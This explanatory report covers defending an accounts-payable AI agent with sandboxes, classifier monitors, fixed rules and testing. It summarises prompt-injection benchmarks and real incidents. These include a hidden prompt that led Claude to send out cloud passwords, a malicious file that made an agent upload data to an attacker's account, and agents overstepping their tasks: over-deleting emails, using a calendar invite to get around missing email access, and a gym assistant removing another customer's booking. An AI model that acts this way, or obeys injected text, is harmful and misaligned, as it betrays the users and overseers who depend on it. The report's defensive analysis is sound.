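Anthropic has reduced the number of permission prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox with boundaries around files and the network. Commands run freely inside those boundaries, and the user gets an approval request only when the agent tries to cross one. In Anthropic's internal testing, this cut prompts by 84%, though the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

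Anthropic has since extended the argument beyond coding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company prefers fixed limits on files, networks and execution to relying solely on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards.

### A person, a fixed rule or a second model

Each kind of approver suits different transactions:

| Approver | Main advantage | Main weakness | Use in accounts payable |
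|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Can phone the supplier and weigh unfamiliar facts | Is slow and loses attention | Bank-detail changes, large payments and new commitments |
| Fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time | Accepts false records and misses cases its authors didn't foresee | Matching and caps for every payment |
| Second model | Can judge cases that no rule describes, without tiring | Makes errors and is open to manipulation | Sending unusual payments to a person |

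A second model needs to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, as Anthropic's classifier does. The software removes the agent's explanations so that mistaken reasoning can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive there.

The classifier makes a fast first pass that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower second pass that re-examines whatever the first one blocked. Anthropic describes a test on 10,000 real tool calls in which the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process only 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone.

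In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier could similarly mistake an instruction to keep invoices moving for consent to the €900 renewal. A fixed rule that requires a purchase order doesn't depend on judging whether the user consented.

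The company couldn't use this design unchanged for payments, because a model that receives no tool results can't compare an invoice with its order. The company would have to give the model both records separately.

### How far coding evidence applies to finance

The Claude Code figures come from programmers whose work was interrupted by approval prompts. A programmer may receive dozens or hundreds of these a day, many of them about commands that are hard to read. An accounts clerk should do better, because the clerk reviews payments as part of the job, can compare each one with an order, and may have to answer for a mistake.

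But some conditions in finance make review harder. Invoices resemble each other, people rush to meet month-end deadlines, and a fraudulent invoice can look normal, whereas the command in Anthropic's experiment was clearly dangerous. Releasing payments in batches, as Coupa's customers do, also means that one click covers many decisions. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor predictor for a finance team, which could do better or worse.

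Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans as unhelpful rather than dangerous, but they evidently considered them. This difference is probably the finding that carries over best to finance work, and it supports asking staff to approve a few whole transactions instead of many technical steps.

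IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the rest. A low rejection rate may mean that staff are careless or that the agent is accurate. Planting a few false requests each month would help the company tell which, provided the payment system can't execute them.

### The review load

The time that review requires follows from the number of requests and the minutes each one takes. For the accounts-payable agent, suppose that 100 invoices a month exceed €5,000 and 20 suppliers change their bank details:

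| What staff review | Requests a month | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 16,000 | 30 seconds | 133 hours |
| Every payment | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 167 hours |
| Large invoices and bank-detail changes | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 hours |

Reviewing every tool call would take 133 hours, most of one employee's month. About 117 of those hours would go on look-ups, which change nothing. Half a minute per call is also too short to compare an invoice with its order and delivery record, so this review would catch little despite being among the most time-consuming kinds.

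The 120 selected requests come to about six per working day, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. Five minutes is also enough for a proper comparison, though phoning a supplier about new bank details may take longer.

Each extra trigger adds to this load. If the novelty tests stopped another 60 payments a month, staff would need five more hours to review them. The company could drop a trigger that rarely finds a problem, but should first consider how much a single missed case could cost.

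Under the amount rule, about 1,900 payments a month go out without anyone seeing them first, so the fixed match and the daily caps have to protect them. Staff could also check a random 1% afterwards, as Dayos does with its password resets. This would take just over an hour and a half a month. It won't stop a false payment, but it may reveal a pattern before the losses grow.

### What a reviewer needs to see

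Five minutes achieve little if the request doesn't contain the facts. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not merely the name of a familiar service. Suppose the agent has read an email announcing that supplier 208 has changed banks. Here are two ways to present the resulting request:

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Update supplier 208?" | Replace the account that receives all payments to supplier 208 |
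| Change | Not shown | Old account ending 4471; new account ending 9026, in a different country |
| Origin | "Supplier requested update" | Email received at 09:12 today from an address the company has never dealt with |
| Checks | "Verified by agent" | Nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier |
| Effect | Not shown | €8,300 due this week would go to the new account and may be impossible to recover |
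| Next step | Approve | Phone the number already in the register, then approve or reject |

A good approval request is short. IMDA warns against giving reviewers long logs or raw data, and recommends including the risk of the action. It cites CodeBuddy, which explains complex commands in plain language. For one database command, CodeBuddy explains that the agent will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged.

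If the same agent proposes an action and explains it, an injected instruction can distort both, so the facts in the good request should come from the mail system, the supplier register and the payment system. If the agent adds a reason, the screen should label it as the agent's account. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not explain its actions faithfully.

The phone number matters for the same reason. A fraudster who writes the email can include their own number and then confirm the new account to anyone who calls.

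### When a process fails partway

Approval doesn't guarantee that a process will finish. Suppose staff approve a €7,400 invoice, and the software then takes four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve €7,400 of the daily cap | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Enter the invoice in the accounts as a debt | Add an entry that cancels it |
| 3 | Mark the invoice as being paid, so no one else pays it | Remove the mark |
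| 4 | Send the payment | None that the company can complete alone |

A compensating action offsets a step that has already taken effect. If T₁ to Tₖ are the completed steps and C₁ to Cₖ are their compensating actions, the software runs the latter in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, then Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

If the payment system rejects the payment in step 4, the software removes the mark, cancels the debt and releases the reservation. Database designers call such a sequence a saga. The accounts will still show both the debt and its cancellation, and someone may already have included the debt in a report.

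The payment comes last because the company can't reliably recall it. A failure in any earlier step then leaves no money to recover.

The software should handle a missing reply from the payment system differently from a rejection, because the payment may still have gone through. Removing the mark at that point could lead another agent to pay the invoice again. The software should first look up the payment by its unique number, and start compensating only after confirming that the payment failed.

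Some effects have no compensating action. If an agent sends someone a supplier's bank details, deleting the agent's copy doesn't remove them from the recipient's computer, and cancelling a contract may need the other party's consent. For such effects, the company has to rely on limits and approval beforehand. As suggested earlier, it can make payments reversible for a few hours by having the payment system hold them.

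Compensating actions need their own access controls. Releasing a reservation frees part of the daily cap, so an agent that could release one after a successful payment could spend the same €7,400 again. Only the payment system should release the reservation, after confirming that no money has left the account.

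## Testing the boundaries, and what recent failures showed

Every control around the accounts-payable agent depends on software blocking an action. For example, the payment system should stop payments at €50,000 a day, and the network supervisor should block unknown servers. A company can check whether these controls work by testing each one with the others disabled, then testing them all together.

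### Testing one boundary at a time

The tester first writes down what each boundary must prevent, in terms that a backend system's records can confirm, such as more than €50,000 leaving the account in a day. A criterion like "the agent resists malicious emails" doesn't work because it describes the model's behaviour rather than what happens to the money.

The tester then assumes that every layer in front of the boundary has failed. A short script can submit the harmful request in the model's place, so the tester doesn't need to fool the model. The test therefore takes little effort and runs the same way every time.

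| Boundary | Effect it must prevent | Layers assumed to have failed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness rule on look-ups | The agent reads another supplier's register entry | Model | A script requests supplier B's entry during work on supplier A's invoice |
| Network supervisor | Data reaches a server that isn't on the list | Model, harness, sandbox | A program in the sandbox tries to contact a server the tester owns |
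| Payment credential | One permission pays twice | Model, harness | The tester submits the same request again |
| Approval of bank details | The register changes without a decision by staff | Model, harness | The tester requests the change directly |
| Daily cap | More than €50,000 leaves in a day | Everything outside the payment system | The tester submits valid payments until the system refuses |

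The tests should run on a copy of the company's systems, with invented suppliers and no real money. The copy needs its own logins and network limits, so a test that goes wrong can't reach the real payment system.

Testing only the complete system can hide a broken control. If the harness refuses every payment above the cap, the payment system never receives one, and the test passes even if someone has switched off the payment system's own cap.

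Tests of fixed rules should concentrate on edge cases: a payment of exactly €5,000, one of €5,000.01, a negative amount, a missing amount, and two requests at the same moment. Each case needs to pass only once until the software changes, though race conditions need repeated runs. OpenAI also recommends testing whether revoked credentials stop working, whether updated tools receive a review, and whether an agent can tamper with its own audit trail.

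### Testing the layers together

Two layers can each pass their own tests and still fail together. For layers A and B, the probability that an attack gets past both is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A has failed)

The last term is B's failure rate on attacks that have already gotten past A. These attacks may also be harder for B to stop, so its failure rate on ordinary attacks can be far too low an estimate.

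VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment. An attacking program that adapts to its target succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the model, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. The safeguards let through roughly 30% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. If, for example, an earlier test on ordinary attacks had put the safeguards' failure rate at 5%, multiplying that by the model's 7.03% would have predicted a combined rate of 0.35%, a sixth of the measured figure.

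Anthropic's rates also differed by an order of magnitude across the four settings it measured, so a company that processes invoices can't assume that a result for coding applies to its own workflow.

A full test includes the people who have to respond. OpenAI recommends that companies run drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, using scenarios such as a compromised tool or an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the accounts-payable agent, the company could plant a series of false payments in the test system and time how long staff take to notice them, stop the agent and confirm that its credentials no longer work. That time is the number of days in the earlier formula for the maximum loss. If the drill takes five days instead of the assumed two, the maximum loss rises from €100,000 to €250,000.

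### Blocked attempts and completed effects

A test needs four counts: harmful effects that took place, harmful actions the agent attempted, legitimate tasks it finished, and legitimate actions the controls blocked. Suppose the company sends the agent 300 malicious invoices and 2,000 genuine ones from its archive, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious invoices that led the agent to request a harmful action | 24 of 300 |
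| Harmful requests blocked by the harness | 21 |
| Harmful requests blocked by the payment system | 3 |
| Completed harmful effects | 0 |
| Genuine invoices finished correctly | 1,930 of 2,000 |
| Genuine invoices wrongly blocked | 40 of 2,000 |

The 24 attempts measure the model, which failed on 8% of the malicious invoices, and the zero measures the whole system. Reporting only the attempts would understate the company's protection, while reporting only the zero would hide how much of that protection depended on the harness.

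Attempts also matter outside testing. OpenAI counts a failure as an incident if it could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect, and bases the severity on both what happened and what could still happen. A blocked payment can therefore be an incident even though no money was lost. The company learns from it that someone is sending malicious invoices and that the agent follows the instructions in some of them.

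The test also counts results for genuine invoices because an agent that refused all work would otherwise pass, having made no harmful payments. Here, 40 genuine invoices were wrongly refused, and another 30 failed for other reasons, such as a misread order number. An invoice correctly held for approval doesn't count as wrongly refused, and the tester should count it as finished once staff approve it.

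### How AgentDojo works, and what it leaves out

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL and FIDES stopped every attack, counts in a similar way. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe four simulated environments with 74 tools between them. Each environment has ordinary tasks for the agent and goals for an attacker, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal:

| Environment | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
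|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the agent comes across text an attacker has planted in a tool's output while working on its task. Fixed code then compares the state of the environment before and after to check whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed code because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool a model used as a judge.

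The benchmark reports three rates: tasks finished with no attack, tasks finished correctly during an attack, and attacks that reached their goal. In 2024, most models' task completion rates were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack. An attacker can therefore disrupt work even when the attack doesn't reach its goal.

One defence in the original tests had the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the tools needed for the task are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. An agent that pays suppliers is always in that position, because the payment tool it needs for its job is also the tool a fraudster needs it to use.

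AgentDojo omits many of the controls that companies place on payments. Nobody approves the agent's actions, and no daily cap or separately issued credential limits them. Each task starts with a fresh context, so the benchmark doesn't test instructions that take effect in a later task. It also doesn't cover a dishonest supplier whose false invoice contains no instructions. A company can use AgentDojo to compare models or defences, but needs separate tests for its own controls.

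### The US government's hijacking tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most resistant models on the benchmark at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's Workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the success rate rose to 81%.

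The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's systems. A fixed set of tests overstates protection against attackers who adapt.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. Across five harmful tasks, an average of 57% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and 80% succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. An attacker who can easily keep sending invoices therefore has a better chance of success than the first-attempt rate suggests.

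The average hid large differences between the five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. CAISI advised reporting each task separately. For the accounts-payable agent, a single rate could combine many harmless notes to suppliers with a few payments to a fraudster.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist hijacking better, but published attack success rates depend heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with government institutes and several model developers. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

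The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers usually know less, but they may have more than one turn.

In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final reply. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Nobody reads the accounts-payable agent's final reply for each of its 2,000 invoices, so the rate of harmful actions is more relevant to this company than the rate of hidden ones.

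A second model used to check the first may be less independent than a company expects, even if it comes from a different developer. In the competition's follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Comparing models this way is still useful for choosing one, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, because robustness varied sharply and didn't consistently follow capability. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

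Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse in another Gray Swan benchmark, which used only very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The model apparently resists many attempts in some situations but fails quickly in others, and a company needs to know which of its own tasks are prone to quick failure.

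OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders in two sets of results. Anthropic's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), give the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts. OpenAI's own figures, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), are average success rates for instructions hidden in content that agents process.

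| Model | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the most robust of the three in Anthropic's test and the least robust in OpenAI's. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Both companies sell the models they tested, which is another reason for buyers to run their own trials.

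The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how they are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, a judging model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a fixed check counted 15.4%. Newer or more capable models in the benchmark did not consistently resist attacks better. By the judging model's count, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. For payments, the company can avoid much of the scoring problem by counting what the payment system recorded.

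### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company improves its controls, repeats the test with 300 malicious invoices, and finds no completed harmful effect. If each invoice has the same probability p of causing harm, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

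p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The true rate could therefore be almost 1%. For a large number of trials n, 3/n gives nearly the same bound. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean trials.

A 1% rate is high if attackers are persistent, because another 300 malicious invoices would have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the tester made all 300 invoices by changing names and amounts in ten templates, and each template always produced the same result, the company would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

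It also requires trials that represent what the agent will face, but attackers look for the cases the tester left out. CAISI measured rates of 11% and 81% on the same model, so even a very precise measurement of the first rate would have been a poor guide to the second.

The bound is more dependable for wrong refusals, because honest suppliers aren't trying to trigger them. If the company replays last month's 2,000 genuine invoices and the controls block none, it can reasonably expect them to block fewer than 0.15% of next month's genuine invoices, as long as those are similar.

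The same arithmetic supports testing each boundary directly. In the earlier table, only three harmful requests reached the payment system. It refused all three, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 63%, so the result is hardly any evidence that its limits work. A tester who submits requests straight to the payment system can check every limit in an afternoon.

### Microsoft's comparison of instructions and enforced rules

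Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that 26.67% of tests ended in a policy violation when only instructions to the model enforced the policy. When Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforced it in software, the rate was 0%, according to the project's README as reported in maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*.

The test was internal and used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. The 26.67% rate could mean 12 of the 45 or 16 of the 60, but Microsoft also says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which points to 12 of 45. With so few prompts, the 95% range for that rate is about 16% to 41%, and no violations in 45 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.4%.

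The main difficulty is that the two figures measure different things, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. The first depends on how a model responds to pressure, and the second on whether code applies a rule. If a violation means an action that the policy forbids, software that blocks every such action should score 0%, whether or not the policy forbids the right actions. Under the accounts-payable company's original four rules, neither the €900 subscription renewal nor the five false invoices of €4,800 spread over three days would count as a violation. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't yet connect sequences of individually permitted calls.

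*Securing MCP* also does not report how many of the 15 valid prompts the enforced policy blocked, which matters because a policy that denied every call would score 0% too.

Microsoft describes the full method in BENCHMARKS.md, in the project's repository. Anyone relying on the comparison should check there how Microsoft defined a violation, whether it wrote the rules before the prompts, and what happened to valid requests, then repeat the test with their own rules. The 26.67% figure does support Microsoft's more modest conclusion that instructions alone shouldn't serve as a security boundary.

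### Failures in working products

Tests can only cover boundaries that someone has already defined. In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's emails and documents. It could expose internal data without any action by the user. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world exploit of this kind in a production system.

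The assistant had no reliable boundary between an outsider's email and the organisation's own content, and none to keep that content out of its outgoing requests. Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect what an attacker could have done, and the only reported use of the flaw was a demonstration by researchers.

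Customers couldn't have added the missing boundaries themselves, because the assistant ran on Microsoft's servers. OpenAI advises companies in this position to find out what evidence the provider can give them about its controls.

A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The assumed boundary was monitoring by the user's company, but the agent sent its requests from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's security software might not have recorded a leak. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

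The accounts-payable agent could have the same blind spot. Its supervisor controls traffic from the company's sandbox, but a tool hosted by another firm makes its own connections. The company can test this by having the tool contact a server the tester owns, then checking whether the company's logs show the connection. If they don't, the company has to limit what it sends to the tool, as narrower permissions would have done for the customers of Salesloft's Drift.

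The third case involved no attacker. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked only to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

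The booking system evidently didn't enforce its time limit or the rule that one customer can't alter another's place. These gaps may have seemed safe as long as people used the ordinary booking page. In its notice, ASD describes no repair to the system. It advises users to review and approve what their agents do, and software developers to check for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

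A test using only malicious documents would have missed this failure, because the pressure came from a legitimate request. The accounts-payable company should also test the agent with ordinary instructions that are hard to satisfy within the rules. For example, the tester could tell the agent to pay every supplier by Friday while a large invoice is still waiting for approval, then check whether the agent has split the payment.

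## How the design differs from conventional defence in depth

The gym-booking assistant did its damage without an attacker or a stolen password. Conventional defence in depth grew up around intruders, dishonest staff and faulty programs, and it has no obvious layer for that case. Most of the layers around an agent are the familiar ones, but several assumptions behind them no longer hold:

| Question | Conventional defence in depth | Layers around an agent |
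|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | An intruder, a dishonest insider or a flawed program | Also a working agent that pursues its task in a way nobody intended |
| How predictable is its path? | Software follows code that developers can inspect | The model chooses each step and may choose differently next time |
| Can data act as instructions? | Only through a flaw that developers can repair | Yes, whenever outside text enters the model's context |
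| What does a valid credential prove? | Who is asking and what they may do | The same, but not that the action serves the task |
| Where is the perimeter? | Around the network and its segments or, under zero trust, around each resource | Also around each tool call, and each operation that a permitted destination offers |
| What counts as an intrusion? | Access without permission | Also a harmful series of permitted calls |

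### An actor with permission

Replies to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) raised the question of who the actor is. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its reply that NIST's definition of a security incident centres on events "without lawful authority". All seven examples in NIST's guide to incident response are caused by an attacker.

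Anthropic offers three cases that don't fit the definition. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that match both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that matches either. In the second, an agent has no email access but finds that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent can't open the personnel system, so it works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters it is allowed to read. Nothing malfunctioned in these cases, and each agent stayed within its permissions. Microsoft raised the same objection, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of the replies.

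Anthropic overstates the novelty of this kind of failure when it claims that it barely existed in traditional software. Hardy's compiler had valid permission to overwrite the billing file, and auditors have always had to deal with clerks who misuse access they need for their jobs. An agent can find a way round an obstacle, as a clerk can, but it works at the speed of software, so the old problem happens more often and is harder to catch in time.

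The accounts-payable company can fill the gap with its own definition of an incident, for example any payment, record change or disclosure outside the assigned task, regardless of who had permission. The €900 subscription renewal would then count as an incident, even though it passed every check on the agent's identity and spending limit.

### Paths nobody wrote, and text that gives orders

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, argues that zero trust already assumes a breach has happened but still relies on users and programs behaving predictably once they have logged in. Agents do not behave predictably, even when nobody has tampered with them.

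One response is "least agency", a term from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits what each tool can do, how often and where. For example, a database tool might accept only a supplier number instead of any query the agent writes. The payment tool with no field for an account number is another example.

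The designs differ more fundamentally in how they treat data. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) explains that on desktop computers, the operating system trusts program code and guards against malicious data. Web applications depend on keeping code and data apart. In an SQL injection attack, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers block the attack by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes them.

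A language model has no equivalent separate channel. Designs such as CaMeL restore part of the separation, at the cost of some tasks.

### Valid logins and permitted destinations

An employee can also pass an attacker's instructions to an agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the prompt contained routine instructions, but hidden among the set-up steps was a request to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. Claude sent the passwords out in 24 of 25 repetitions.

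The employee, the login and the machine were all genuine. Filters that check whether the agent's actions match the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have worked. A conventional security team would recognise both limits, but might have applied them to strangers rather than to a trusted colleague's own session.

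The network perimeter needs similar rethinking. An outside researcher demonstrated a version of the earlier file-theft example on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent use the attacker's key to upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The network filter let the data through because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now describes approving an address as granting every function available there, and it has added a check that rejects any key except the session's own.

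Anthropic's zero trust guide also reverses the traditional priority given to network segmentation. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access controls, reports that the guide treats segmentation as a backstop and relies mainly on each service to accept only the callers listed in its policy. At the accounts-payable company, the payment system would refuse requests from the reporting program even if both ran in the same part of the network.

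Attacks are hardest to detect when every call is authorised. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, permitted call. The checkpoint before the call therefore matters more than the log.

### What carries over unchanged

Despite these differences, an agent still acts through ordinary operations such as opening files, making network connections and starting programs, and the operating system can restrict each of these without interpreting language. Virtual machines, sandboxes, short-lived credentials, version control and audit logs work as they did before. A payment cap of €50,000 a day applies whether a clerk or an agent submits the request.

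In the cases Anthropic describes, the older, standard isolation software held, while the components Anthropic had written itself had flaws. Three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, for instance, involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. A developer who downloaded a project to review it could set off an attacker's program just by opening the folder, because Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted it. The fix was to ask before reading the settings, a precaution that predates language models by decades.

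NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement among respondents that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adaptation for agents. The adaptation matters most when a designer estimates how much protection several layers provide together.

### Why the failure rates don't simply multiply

The usual case for layers appears in the reply from TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies. It argues that layers make it less likely that any single failure grows into a serious incident. That is true, but it is tempting to go further and multiply the failure rates. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, all three miss:

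0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, such as wording that misleads any language model. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so its own tests give the same result as before. On the other 95% of attacks, its miss rate x must satisfy:

0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, so x ≈ 0.053

If the layers fail independently on that remainder, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

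0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

The total is about 5%, fifty times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from the shared weakness. A company might respond by adding a fourth layer. The gain depends on whether that layer has the same weakness:

| Layers | Attacks that get through | Expected number from 300 malicious invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Three layers with the shared weakness | 5.0% | 15 |
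| A fourth layer like the other three | 5.0% | 15 |
| A fourth layer without the weakness that misses half of all attacks | 2.5% | 7.5 |

A fourth filter of the same kind may catch nine attacks in ten when tested alone but add almost nothing to the first three, because it misses mostly the same attacks. A much weaker control that fails for different reasons can halve the number of attacks that get through.

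Layers can also weaken each other. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but it also keeps out the monitoring software that many companies install on every machine, so those companies can't count that software as another layer around the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

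### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced the problem of shared failure long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable on their own, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because separate programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

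The experiment refutes the multiplication, but using several versions still helps because a vote can correct the errors they don't share. The lesson applies to fixed rules as much as to language models. Suppose one team writes the daily payment cap into the harness and another writes it into the payment system, both from the sentence "no more than €50,000 a day". If both teams reset the total at midnight, both copies allow two days' payments within a few minutes. Neither team made a programming error, but the second copy gives no protection because both teams interpreted the ambiguous rule in the same way.

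### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%.

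Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing two checking models with more accurate ones should reduce the number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A second model that reviews the accounts-payable agent's work could likewise approve a misread invoice if it would have misread the invoice the same way.

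The pattern extends to forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the correlations typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. Some questions may have appeared in the models' training data, but removing the suspect ones left the average correlation almost unchanged.

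*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested the common remedy of asking several models and taking the majority answer. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Instead of using a majority vote, a security check can let any one model stop a payment, so an attack gets through only if every model misses it. In the Colombian test, all 15 models got the same 1.6% of questions wrong, while the best model alone got 9.5% wrong. By that measure the extra models helped, but much less than they would have if their errors were independent. Even if each were wrong half the time, 15 independent models would all fail together on only 0.003% of questions. Letting any model stop a payment also increases false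 alarms, because a mistaken objection from any of them delays an invoice.

None of these three studies tested models on detecting attacks, and the oldest models in them are well behind current ones. The Gray Swan competition is closer to the accounts-payable case, and attacks that succeeded against one developer's model often succeeded against another's there too. A company can reasonably expect a second model to catch some of what the first one misses, but it should measure how much by testing the second model on attacks that have already succeeded.

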